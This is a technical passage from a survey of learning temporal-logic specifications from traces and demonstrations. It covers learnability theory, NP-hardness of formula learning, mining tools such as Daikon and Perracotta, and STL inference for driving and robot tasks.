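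In the fourth statement of the mining problem, an automaton with probabilities on its transitions generates the scenarios. Ammons and colleagues assume that correct scenarios are common and incorrect ones rare. The learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton whose distribution is within a distance ε of the true one. It must do so in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of event types.

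This allows for errors in the data, but earlier work had shown that no efficient learner exists for reasonable measures of distance. An efficient method exists for a restricted class of automata without loops, but many specifications need loops, including any rule that lets an agent ask and delete repeatedly. Ammons and colleagues therefore used a method with no guarantee for their mining tool. The assumption about frequency also means that rare correct behavior, such as the response to an unusual emergency, is treated as probable error.

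Drawing the examples at random isn't enough by itself. Kalavasis and colleagues cite another theorem of Angluin's, from 1988, which shows that if a collection isn't identifiable in the limit, for every learner there is some language and some way of sampling from it such that the learner fails to settle on the right answer with probability at least one third. The probabilistic version of the mining problem avoids this only because it restricts the possible distributions and allows an approximate answer.

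**Questions to a teacher.** The learner so far has had to take whatever examples arrive, but Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that can ask questions. Two kinds of question matter most here, and the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define both. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and asks whether the automaton accepts exactly the language. If it doesn't, the teacher gives a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly.

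Angluin's L* algorithm uses both kinds of question to learn any regular language exactly. The number of questions is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton for the language and the length of the teacher's counterexamples. The "approve each" specification needs an automaton with only three states (no current approval, a current approval, and a violation), so a learner would need few questions.

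Membership queries are natural to ask a person, since the owner can probably say whether "approve, delete, delete" is acceptable. But infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of such answers, so the learner also needs equivalence queries, which are much harder to answer. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is exactly the rule the owner wants, which is what validation is supposed to settle. An owner who could answer reliably, with a counterexample whenever the answer is no, would already have a good grasp of the specification. Dodds's clients, who had never thought about many of the situations, would struggle even with some membership queries.

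### Finding a small formula

A learner given labelled traces still has to find a formula that fits them. This is easy if the formula can be any length, because it can spell out each good trace step by step. But such a formula rejects every trace it doesn't list, so it is useless as a general rule. Researchers therefore look for small formulas, which are also easier to read.

In *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) define a problem whose input is a set of good traces, a set of bad traces and a limit B. The task is to decide whether there is an LTL formula of size at most B that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas, so ¬delete W approve has size 4: *delete*, ¬*delete*, *approve* and the whole formula.

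They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT into formula learning. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". The translation represents each variable x by two facts, "x is true" and "x is false". It creates a good trace for each clause, in which the facts that would satisfy the clause hold at every step. It also creates a good trace for each variable, in which both of its facts hold. The only bad trace contains no facts.

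With m variables, the limit is B = 2m − 1, which is enough for a formula that joins m facts with "or", one for each variable. The facts in this formula give a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and Bordais and colleagues show that any formula within the limit leads to such a solution. The hard part is choosing which few facts to mention. The temporal operators play no significant part in the proof because nothing changes over time in these traces.

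*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) extends the result to formulas with any choice of binary operators, which join two subformulas, such as "or" and "until". The problem becomes easy for LTL if the number of binary operators is fixed in advance, because long chains of the other operators then add little. On an infinite trace, for instance, F G F p means the same as G F p. For computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, the problem stays NP-complete even with that number fixed when formulas can use "next".

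Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, identify which operators make learning hard when formulas have neither negation nor "until". For a fixed set of events, learning a formula from examples is NP-complete if formulas can combine "next" with "and" or "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". All other combinations are easy, but most interesting rules need at least one of the four hard pairs.

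NP-hardness implies that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, but typical or small instances may still be easy. Mascle and colleagues describe a naive algorithm that tries every formula in order of size. Its running time grows linearly with the number and length of the traces, but exponentially with the size of the formula. With two kinds of event, their bound on the number of formulas is about 17 million up to size 5 and about 300 trillion up to size 10. Practical tools do better by using solvers for logical constraints or by searching on graphics processors. The formulas of most interest are small anyway, because people have to read them.

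A faster search can still return the wrong formula. Suppose the owner labels "approve, delete" and "approve, delete, approve, delete" as good, and "delete" and "approve, delete, delete" as bad. Of the three original rules, only the approve-each rule fits all four labels, and its formula has size 11. But one of the smallest LTL formulas that fits is X ¬X delete, with size 4. It requires the trace to have a second step and forbids a deletion at the third. It accepts "delete, delete", in which nothing was approved, and rejects "approve, list, delete", which should be allowed. The owner can rule out this formula by labelling those two traces, but the next smallest formula may have a different fault. Gold's result for labelled examples guarantees that this process ends but gives no bound on the number of labels needed.

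### Learning rewards from behavior

Research on reward functions ran into a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function that the behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterize the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. When there are finitely many states and the reward R depends only on the state, the policy π is optimal exactly if, for every action a,

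(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the person keeps following the policy. The inequality requires that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average.

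Many reward functions make a person's observed behavior optimal. R = 0 always does, since a person who is indifferent to everything has no reason to act differently. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of two solutions. The learner needs another criterion to choose among them.

All this assumes that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behavior. Suppose the owner deletes the family photographs. The owner may be rational and have wanted them gone, may have wanted to keep them but be systematically bad at getting what they want, or may have no preferences and act purely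 from habit. All three descriptions can predict exactly the same actions.

Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate descriptions, such as one in which the person is perfectly rational and is rewarded for doing whatever they in fact do, are about as simple as any description of the behavior can be. The description that people would recognize as true may well be more complicated. Choosing it requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't be inferred from the behavior.

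Some of this carries over to temporal logic. The formula that accepts every trace corresponds to the zero reward, since it fits any set of correct traces. It is also the simplest formula, so a learner that is given only correct traces and favors short formulas will always choose it. Temporal logic has no counterpart to the ambiguity between a reward and its multiples, because a formula only accepts or rejects a trace and has no scale.

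A learner can also infer more about rewards from optimal behavior than about rules from acceptable behavior. If a person acts optimally, every action they passed over was no better than the one they took, so each choice gives some evidence about the alternatives. A trace that satisfies a specification gives no such evidence. An agent that never deleted two files after one approval may have been forbidden to, or may never have had two files to delete.

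Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about rewards and planners, so it doesn't apply directly to LTL formulas. But the problem of separating wishes from mistakes also arises whenever the traces or labels come from fallible people. If a demonstration contains an unapproved deletion, either the rule permits it or the person slipped. To handle this, Ammons and colleagues assume that errors are rare, and Fahim and colleagues set a limit on misclassification. Both approaches are reasonable for a well-tested program or a decent sensor. They are harder to justify for a person who makes the same mistake regularly, because that mistake looks the same in the data as behavior the rule permits.

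## Experiments on mining specifications from running software

Gold's theorem rules out a tool that always recovers the right rule from correct runs alone. Practical mining tools therefore consider only certain kinds of rule, and their developers accept that some of the output will be wrong. For example, the early tool Daikon finds conditions on a program's values, such as "the balance is never negative". Another early tool, built by Ammons and colleagues, finds rules about the order of a program's actions, such as "close every connection after use".

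### Conditions on values

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, which are conditions that hold every time a program reaches a particular point. An invariant at the start of a function is a precondition, and one at the end is a postcondition. Daikon adds code that records the values of the program's variables at these points, and the user runs the program on a set of tests. Daikon fills in a list of templates, such as x = a, x ≤ y and z = ax + by + c, with every suitable combination of up to three variables. It checks each candidate against the recorded values and discards it at the first violation. It outputs the candidates that survive.

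One of their examples is a function that adds y to a stored number x. Three of its recorded runs were:

| x before | y | x after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

After the first run, "x ends at 3", "y is 1" and "x grows by 1" are all possible. The second run rules out "x ends at 3". But y is 1 in every recorded run, so Daikon reports that the function adds 1 to x, when it actually adds y.

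Some patterns appear in the observed runs only by chance. Suppose a variable x takes whole-number values spread evenly from −100 to 100. The chance that x is never 0 in 50 observations is 78 percent, so reporting "x is not 0" would mean little. In 2,000 observations, that chance falls below one in 10,000, so luck is a poor explanation. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) explains that Daikon calculates such probabilities and reports a condition only if the probability of seeing it by chance is below a limit that the user sets. This helps with coincidences but not with the function that adds y, because a thousand more runs with y = 1 would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

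In the 2001 experiments, Daikon recovered all the formally stated conditions in two chapters of a textbook about deriving programs from specifications. For a program that sums an array of n numbers, Ernst and colleagues generated 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements. Daikon found that the result equals the sum, as the book states. It also found that n equals the length of the array. The program needs this condition to be correct, but the book's specification omits it. Daikon also reported that n is always between 7 and 13, which was true only of the test arrays. This condition disappeared when they used arrays with more varied lengths.

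*Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) tested how many of Daikon's conditions hold beyond the recorded runs. Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on 11 small Java programs and passed the results to ESC/Java, a checker that analyzes code without running it and looks for errors such as reading past the end of an array. The checker confirmed 530 of Daikon's 554 conditions, or 96 percent. It needed another 55 that Daikon had missed, so Daikon supplied 91 percent of what the checker required. However, ESC/Java takes shortcuts, such as assuming that loops run at most once. Nimmer and Ernst also added tests for all but one of the programs, so Daikon might do worse with the tests that programs usually come with.

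The 96 percent measures agreement between the conditions and the code, so a condition that accurately describes an error in the code will pass too.

### Rules about order

Ammons and colleagues mine rules from the calls a program makes to a library. Their main example is a server that uses sockets, which are endpoints for network connections. The server should create a listening socket, bind it to an address and start listening. Whenever a client connects, the server accepts the connection, which creates a new socket for that client. It reads and writes data through the new socket, then closes it. Before finishing, it closes the listening socket.

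The example program does all this except on one path. If a certain condition holds after a write, the program returns immediately and never closes the listening socket. The mining tool works in five steps:

1. A tracer records every call to the socket library, with its arguments and results. In one short run, the listening socket is number 7, and the sockets for two clients are numbers 8 and 10.
2. The tool links calls that depend on each other. Binding socket 7 depends on the call that created it, while the calls on socket 8 are independent of those on socket 10. An expert first has to list which calls change a socket's state and which rely on it.
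3. The tool cuts the trace into scenarios, with standard names in place of the socket numbers. It builds one scenario around each call of a type that the user chooses, here *accept*, by collecting a limited number of related calls before and after it.
4. A learning algorithm builds an automaton that generates the scenarios, with a weight on each edge for how often they use it. The algorithm merges states that are likely to lead to the same next few calls. As a result, the automaton also accepts sequences that nobody recorded, such as a longer series of reads and writes.
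5. The tool removes the edges that a scenario is unlikely to pass through. Raw counts would be misleading here. In one example, loops account for 10,000 steps each, while an edge that every scenario must take has a count of only 5. The tool therefore calculates the probability of passing through each edge.

The result is a small diagram of socket use that a person can inspect. If the early return is rare, the recorded runs probably don't include it, so the mined rule requires the program to close the listening socket. A verifier can then check every path through the code, including untested ones, and report the one that returns early. Ammons and colleagues didn't build such a verifier, and their experiment checked recorded traces instead.

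### When errors are common

The method assumes that "common behavior is often correct behavior". Suppose instead that 97 of 100 recorded runs of the server end with the early return and only 3 close the listening socket. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the tool would remove the closing step as noise, and the mined rule would allow servers to leave their sockets open. A verifier using this rule would report no error in the program. Given the logs of an agent that nearly always deletes files without asking, the tool would likewise produce a rule that allows deletion without approval.

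In their main experiment, Ammons and colleagues collected traces from programs for X11, a system that manages windows on Unix computers. They were looking for a rule about copying and pasting, which the X11 manual states in English. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the timestamp of the event that led to the claim, such as a mouse click. Several of the programs broke this rule, and these errors kept the tool from finding the rule when it trained on all the traces.

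They then brought in an expert. The tool mined a specification from one program, the expert approved it, and the tool checked the remaining programs against it one at a time. Whenever a trace failed, the expert compared it with the manual and either added it to the training data or rejected it. The results for the 16 programs were:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Starting program, which the expert accepted | 1 |
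| Passed automatically | 4 |
| Failed because the specification was still too strict | 6 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |
| Broke the manual's rule harmlessly | 3 |

The final specification had six states and nine edges and closely matched the manual. However, the expert had used the manual to decide which traces to keep, which weakens the match as evidence for mining. The expert also pruned the automaton by hand, since there was too little data for the automatic method. When Ammons and colleagues compared hand pruning with the automatic method, the results differed on 5 of 27 states.

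The experiment still found two real bugs and turned an English rule into a formal one. It also exposed a fault in the manual. The three harmless violations came from programs that used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol, a use the manual's rule didn't allow for.

### Imperfect traces from large programs

Yang, Evans and colleagues (2006) built Perracotta to mine rules from large programs without an expert to sort the traces. The tool looks for a single pattern, in which two events strictly alternate. This pattern covers many rules about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. For example, a program should release a lock after acquiring it and before acquiring it again.

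A strict check would reject such a rule after one missed release. Perracotta instead divides the trace into groups, each with one or more P's followed by one or more S's, and calculates the fraction of groups that contain exactly one of each. For the trace PS PS PPS PS, the fraction is three quarters. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.90 in their two larger experiments.

This tolerates occasional errors but not common ones. Suppose a program acquires a lock 100 times and fails to release it 10 scattered times. The trace then has 90 groups, 10 of which contain an extra P. Only 80 of the 90 groups, or 89 percent, fit the rule, so Perracotta would drop it.

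Traces can be imperfect even if the program is correct. A good test suite includes some wrong calls to see how the program handles them. Traces may also omit which lock each call refers to. If a program acquires lock 1, acquires lock 2, releases lock 2 and releases lock 1, both locks follow the rule, but a trace without their names shows two acquisitions in a row.

The largest experiment used 17 traces from the core of Windows Vista, with 5.8 million events in total. Perracotta found 7,611 pairs above the threshold, too many to read. Yang and colleagues removed pairs in which the first function leads to a call to the second, which are rarely informative. They also kept only pairs with similar names, such as ExAcquireFastMutexUnsafe and ExReleaseFastMutexUnsafe. This left 142 pairs, and they judged 56 of them useful.

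Perracotta found four of the 16 rules that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks. It missed seven because the relevant events didn't occur in the traces, and five because the rules didn't fit its templates. It also found useful rules that weren't among the 16.

Yang and colleagues then gave ten mined rules to a program verifier and discovered a serious bug in the Windows file system. The code could acquire the same lock twice on a path for handling exceptional conditions and halt the system. Microsoft's developers confirmed and fixed the bug. As in the socket example, ordinary runs followed the rule and the error lay on an unusual path. The process wasn't fully automatic, since interpreting the verifier's results for one rule took about a day.

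In a smaller experiment on Daisy, a toy file system, a verifier found a harmless violation of a mined locking rule. The code sometimes broke the rule at one level, but another lock at a lower level still protected the data. The rule described how the program usually behaved, and safety didn't depend on it.

Yang and colleagues argue that testing makes a program's main paths correct, so the remaining bugs tend to be on rare ones. This is plausible for crashes and freezes, which testers notice. But a program can violate a requirement on its main path for years if nobody tests for that requirement.

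### Mining from source code

Recorded runs cover only the behavior that the tests exercise. In *Static Specification Mining Using Automata-Based Abstractions*, Shoham, Yahav and colleagues instead analyze the code of programs that use a library, without running them. Plenty of such code is available online, but running it would require building each program and setting up a suitable environment.

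The analysis covers every path through the code, but it can also include sequences of calls that never occur, so the mined rules may allow too much. A major difficulty is working out when two variables refer to the same object. The crudest version of the analysis produced automata that allowed an average of about four different calls in each state. The most precise version reduced this to 1.3, which ruled out much more misuse.

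Shoham and colleagues mined specifications for 14 programming interfaces from 17 Java benchmarks. By inspecting the code, they confirmed that their most precise analysis had produced the ideal specification for five of them. Some of the other nine may also have been ideal, since some of the code was too complex to check by hand or had no source available. For a library that handles digital signatures, their tool correctly separated the sequence for signing (prepare to sign, add data, sign) from the one for verifying (prepare to verify, add data, verify). A tool that mines only pairs of events, like Perracotta, couldn't separate them. For a library that prints text, however, their tool imposed an order on two printing functions that programmers can use in any order.

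Analyzing the code doesn't remove the problem of common errors. If the tool combines everything it finds, the resulting rule permits every mistake in the code. Shoham and colleagues also tried discarding rare patterns, but this again assumes that common behavior is correct. Their tool couldn't analyze programs longer than a few tens of thousands of lines in reasonable time.

### Command-line programs

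Mining has done much better on Unix terminal commands, such as *rm*, which deletes files, and *cp*, which copies them. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) mined specifications for 60 commands and got 59 right.

The tool Caruca first has a language model, GPT-4o, read a command's manual and list the options and types of input that the command accepts. The list was perfect for 116 of 120 commands. Caruca uses the model only for this step, whereas in other work language models write postconditions directly. Caruca then generates many combinations of options, inputs and existing files, and runs the command on each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything. For *rm* alone, there are about 8.7 million combinations. Caruca records which files the command reads, creates, changes or deletes, and uses fixed rules to convert these records into preconditions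 and postconditions. For example, *rm* deletes a file but fails on a directory unless the user adds the option -r.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications with those that developers had written by hand for four other tools, which speed up scripts or find bugs in them. One of the bug-finding tools still caught all 12 bugs in its test scripts when it used Caruca's specifications. Caruca failed only on *git*, a command for managing versions of code, because git's behavior depends on a stored project history that Caruca doesn't simulate.

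The handwritten specifications also had errors. One of them implied that it is always safe to split a file into parts, run *grep* on each part and join the outputs. This works when *grep* prints the matching lines, but with the option -c it counts them, so the result would be several counts instead of one total. Because of such errors, Lamprou and colleagues judged Caruca against that tool's specifications only for the uses of each command that appear in the tool's tests.

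Several features of the setting make mining easier. The commands are well tested and have manuals, and the evaluation left out commands without manuals. Their main effects are on files, which makes those effects easy to observe. People also use few options at a time. Of the more than 665,000 command uses that Lamprou and colleagues collected from public scripts, over 99 percent had at most two options.

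The biggest advantage is that Caruca can run a command in any situation it can set up, so it doesn't depend on a rare event appearing in a recording. Each run in effect answers a membership query, as in Angluin's work. But the answers only show what the command does, and Caruca "treats commands as correct". If *rm* had a bug that deleted the wrong file, the mined specification would include the bug.

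Even in this setting, coverage is hard to establish. Only 10 percent of the collected uses exactly match one that Caruca tries. The figure rises to 98 percent if different file names, numbers and text count as equivalent, but they aren't always equivalent. The command *xargs*, for instance, runs whatever command its input text names.

In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, specifications like these would belong in the world model, because they describe how actions change files. They could help identify which commands count as deletion under the rule against deleting files without approval. Caruca can detect that *cp* overwrites an existing file, but it can't determine whether the owner counts that as deletion.

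### Mined conditions and programmers' intentions

Most of these experiments compare mined rules with code or with documents about it. In *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) instead compared mined rules with conditions that programmers had written into their own code. They used Eiffel, a language that encourages programmers to write contracts, which are preconditions, postconditions and similar conditions that the computer can check as the program runs. They ran Daikon on 25 units of code, from widely used libraries to student work, using *CITADEL*, which adapts Daikon to Eiffel. Daikon produced more than 19,500 conditions.

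For every 100 conditions that programmers had written, Daikon produced roughly 500 relevant ones and another 250 that were incorrect or irrelevant. It found only about 60 of the original 100, probably in part because it can only find conditions that fit its templates. Mining can therefore strengthen programmers' contracts considerably, but it doesn't replace them.

Contracts are an imperfect record of what programmers intend. Polikarpova and colleagues note that they are usually partial and occasionally wrong. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller and colleagues, 2014) found that about three quarters of the contracts in the projects it studied only check that some data is present. Simple contracts can still help a mining tool. In *Inferring Better Contracts* (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011), a tool that started from them inferred 75 percent of the complete contracts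 for a library of data structures.

In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), Meyer gives a more general reason for not relying on mining alone. He argues that contracts from inference alone would reflect only "the program as it is, bugs included", and that programmers should specify what the code is supposed to do. He still recommends inferring loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats. A verifier needs them to complete a proof, but they aren't a fundamental part of the specification, and many programmers find them tedious to write.

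A programmer still has to decide whether a condition that Daikon reports should be a requirement. For example, Daikon reported that a stack (a list in which a program adds and removes items at one end) never contains a null (a special value meaning "no object"). Ernst and colleagues explain that this was true only because no test had added one. The programmer could decide that nulls are acceptable and add a test that includes one, after which Daikon would stop reporting the condition. Or the programmer could decide that nulls don't belong in the stack and make the condition a requirement. The recorded runs give no reason to prefer either decision.

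## Experiments on inferring signal temporal logic from demonstrations

A mining tool infers rules from a program's own runs, including buggy ones. Demonstrations should be closer to what people want, because they come from someone trying to do the task properly. Many record physical tasks, such as driving or moving objects with a robot arm, in which positions and speeds vary continuously. Researchers often express the rules learned from these recordings in STL, so the learner has to find the formula's structure as well as its thresholds and time windows. Some of the most informative experiments use LTL or a close relative instead, but they run into the same problems.

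### Robustness

Most STL learners rely on robustness, the number that measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of the formula φ at time t. The definition builds up from thresholds:

- **Threshold:** ρ(x ≥ c, t) = x(t) − c.
- **And:** ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- **Always:** ρ(G φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the times t′ in the operator's window.
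- **Eventually:** ρ(F φ, t) is the largest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times.

"Not" reverses the sign of the robustness, and "or" takes the larger of two robustness values. A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A trace with zero robustness lies on the boundary, which satisfies a rule of the form "at least c".

Suppose a car records its gap to the car ahead once a second:

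| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in meters | 12 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Gap minus 10 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |

The rule "the gap is always at least 10 meters" has robustness −3, the smallest number in the bottom row. The rule "the gap is eventually at least 10 meters" has robustness 3, the largest. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a rule with robustness −3.

The earlier rule about following distance let the gap fall below 10 meters if it recovered within 2 seconds. The largest value in the bottom row is 2 from seconds 0 to 2, 1 from seconds 1 to 3, and 3 from seconds 2 to 4. "Always" takes the smallest of these, so the robustness is 1. The car would still have obeyed the rule if every gap in the recording had been a meter shorter.

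### Fitting the numbers in a template

The simplest way to learn an STL formula is for someone to supply its structure and leave blanks for the numbers. Take the template "the gap is always at least c" and three recorded drives, whose smallest gaps were 4.1, 3.6 and 5.0 meters. Any c up to 3.6 fits all three, so the drives alone don't determine the rule. A common choice is the tightest fit, which is the largest c that every drive satisfies. This gives

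G (gap ≥ 3.6)

Under this rule, the three drives have robustness values of 0.5, 0 and 1.4 meters. The second drive alone determines the number, and further drives can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

If the demonstrations also include a reckless drive that came within 1.2 meters of the car ahead, and the learner treats it as another good example, the tightest rule becomes "always at least 1.2". That one recording cuts the safety distance by two thirds, and adding a thousand careful drives wouldn't restore it.

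If somebody labels the reckless drive as bad, any c above 1.2 and up to 3.6 separates it from the others. The learner could choose the midpoint, 2.4, which leaves a margin of 1.2 meters on each side. Without labels, the learner could discard the most extreme drive, which here is the reckless one, and return to 3.6. But with only the three careful drives, the same policy would discard the second and raise the limit to 4.1, which forbids an acceptable drive.

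None of the drives took place in fog. The rule G (gap ≥ 3.6) still applies in fog because it has no weather condition, but the recordings contain no evidence that 3.6 meters is enough there. Adding a second template, "whenever there is fog, the gap is at least d", doesn't help. All the drives satisfy it vacuously for any d, even a kilometer, so there is no tightest fit from which to infer the right distance.

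A tight fit can be misleading in clear weather too. If the three drivers had never come within 80 meters of another car because the road was empty, the tightest rule would still require a gap of 80 meters. An earlier tool, TeLEx, learned STL formulas from positive examples alone by looking for tight fits. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) argue in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that tightness may not be the most informative measure when the demonstrators are pursuing a goal.

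Their own method can identify which states the demonstrations settle by checking whether every set of numbers that fits the demonstrations gives the same answer. In the driving example, a gap of 4 meters is acceptable under every value of c that fits, but a gap of 3 meters is acceptable under only some of them. This shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, though the car's owner still has to decide about every gap below 3.6 meters.

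### Starting from a given formula

Some work that combines STL with demonstrations takes the formulas from the user instead of inferring them. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) use the formulas to compute the robustness of each demonstration, rank the demonstrations by it and turn the ranking into rewards for training a robot. In one example, two paths cross a 36-cell grid and reach the goal in time, but one passes through forbidden cells. The robot gets a negative reward only for those cells, since the rest of the path may be fine.

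If an engineer supplies the rule "always at least 3.6", the reckless drive has robustness −2.4 and ranks last, so the robot learns to avoid what that driver did. A learner that infers the rule might instead change it to fit the drive. Ranking can therefore handle bad demonstrations only because someone has already written the specification.

Ranking by several rules requires combining their robustness values, which may be in different units. Suppose a car is 3 meters inside its distance limit and 1 meter per second inside its speed limit. The speed value is smaller. In kilometers per hour, however, it is 3.6, so the distance value is now smaller even though the drive is the same. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, deal with this by assuming that they know the range of each rule's robustness in advance and rescaling the values.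 They also point out that a simple sum can hide a rule that is close to being violated. Robustness values of 3, 0 and 1 have the same sum as 2, 1 and 1, but the second set is preferable because no rule is on the edge of violation.

*Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) explains why a user might want to write a formula as well as give demonstrations. A speed limit on the robot's hand that applies only near fragile objects takes one sentence to state but could take an enormous number of demonstrations to show, because the learner would need to see fast and slow movements, both near to and far from fragile and sturdy objects, to tell which combination matters. In the paper's system, a person demonstrates pouring from a cup and then adds the rule that the robot must not tip the cup until it is close to the bowl. The robot learns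 a movement that stays near the demonstration while obeying the rule.

### Searching for the structure

Without a template, the learner has to search for the formula's structure. One way is to enumerate formulas from shortest to longest and keep those that agree with the labeled examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this for LTL on finite traces. When several candidates remain, the learner picks two, finds a trace on which they disagree, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate. The teacher never has to look at a formula, so the method avoids the equivalence queries that Angluin's algorithm needs.

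In the main example, a robot picks up and delivers objects, and it must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point the learner's best guess requires only that a delivery follows every pickup, and the correct formula is another candidate. The learner asks the teacher about the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the best guess allows and the correct formula doesn't. The teacher rejects the trace, and the correct formula becomes the best guess. The whole process takes 20 labeled traces, or 16 if the teacher also gives a hint in English that the robot should deliver an object after picking it up.

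Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 known formulas, 20 of them on arbitrary traces and 16 in four small simulated environments. When the learner compared its guess with every remaining rival formula, it identified all 36 in every run. It needed an average of 16.2 labeled traces for the first group and 12.5 for the second, far fewer than the theory might suggest, which shows the value of choosing examples well. A driver could similarly find the limit on the gap by answering questions. If 1.2 meters is too close and 3.6 is fine, four questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow that range to 15 centimeters. The learner could also ask about fog.

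However, the teacher in these experiments was a program that already had the correct formula and never made a mistake. The learner was also given the size of that formula to within one symbol. Wrong hints made the learner less accurate when it used them to exclude candidates. With one kind of wrong hint, it identified the formula in only 58 of 100 runs.

The computation needed for enumeration also grows quickly with formula size. For formulas of size 7 with three basic facts, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates and took about 8 seconds. Raising the size limit by one produced 31.4 million candidates in a single run and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Learning STL is harder because each structure also has thresholds and time windows to fit.

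Decision trees avoid listing whole formulas. The learner looks for a simple STL test that separates good traces from bad ones as well as possible, splits the traces according to the result, and repeats the process on each group. Suppose it first asks whether a car ever exceeded 20 meters per second. Among the cars that did, a smallest gap of 30 meters might best separate the good drives from the bad. Among the slower ones, the best threshold might be 3.6 meters. Joining the two branches gives a single formula:

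(F (speed > 20) ∧ G (gap ≥ 30)) ∨ (G (speed ≤ 20) ∧ G (gap ≥ 3.6))

This works well as a classifier but is flawed as a traffic rule, because a car that briefly exceeds 20 meters per second must then keep 30 meters away for the whole drive, including at traffic lights. A learner that picks one good split at a time gets no signal of this flaw if the recorded drives don't include such a case.

Most early work used decision trees and other kinds of combinatorial search. More recent systems train a neural network whose parts correspond to STL operators. The network learns the formula's structure and numerical parameters together, and a person can read the result as a formula.

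### Robot arms and blocks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, used a network of this kind on simulated robot tasks. In the first task, an arm had to place a block in a basket without violating a constraint on its position. They collected 2,000 trajectories, labeled each one as a success or a failure, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The learned formula was

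G₁₇₋₁₉ (99.86 < x < 147.14 ∧ 59.64 < y < 89.97)

The formula requires the block to stay inside a rectangle for the last few of the 20 time steps. It misclassified 0.5 percent of the test trajectories, compared with 1.25 percent for the same network with ordinary training. The formula is short and easy to check against a picture of the table. But it does not restrict where the block goes before step 17, so it would accept a block that strayed anywhere and then came back.

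In the second task, the arm had to place block A in the basket and then block B. With another 2,000 trajectories, the error was 2.18 percent. But the learned formula requires only that block A stay in a certain rectangle from step 24 to step 38, and doesn't mention block B. In this data, the position of block A was enough to distinguish the successes from most of the failures, and Li and colleagues regard the formula as a simplified but sufficient specification.

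The formula is sufficient for sorting these recordings, but not for controlling a robot. A robot that placed block A and then stopped would satisfy the formula, and a verifier would confirm this. The recorded trajectories came from attempts at the whole task, in which the two blocks' movements were related, but a robot built to satisfy the formula need not preserve that relation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem with stand-ins, and it occurs here even though the formula's error rate looked good.

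### Guarantees about a learned formula

Li and colleagues add a statistical guarantee by a method called conformal prediction. They set aside some labeled trajectories for calibration and give each a score for how badly the formula fits its label. The score is lowest when the formula puts the trajectory clearly on the right side, higher when the robustness is close to zero, and highest when it is clearly on the wrong side. For a new trajectory, the method tries out each possible label, "success" and "failure", and calculates

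p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration trajectories. If n is 99 and four of them have scores at least as high as the new one would have with the label "success", then p is 5/100. The method keeps every label whose p is above a chosen level α. With α at 0.1, it would rule out "success" in this case.

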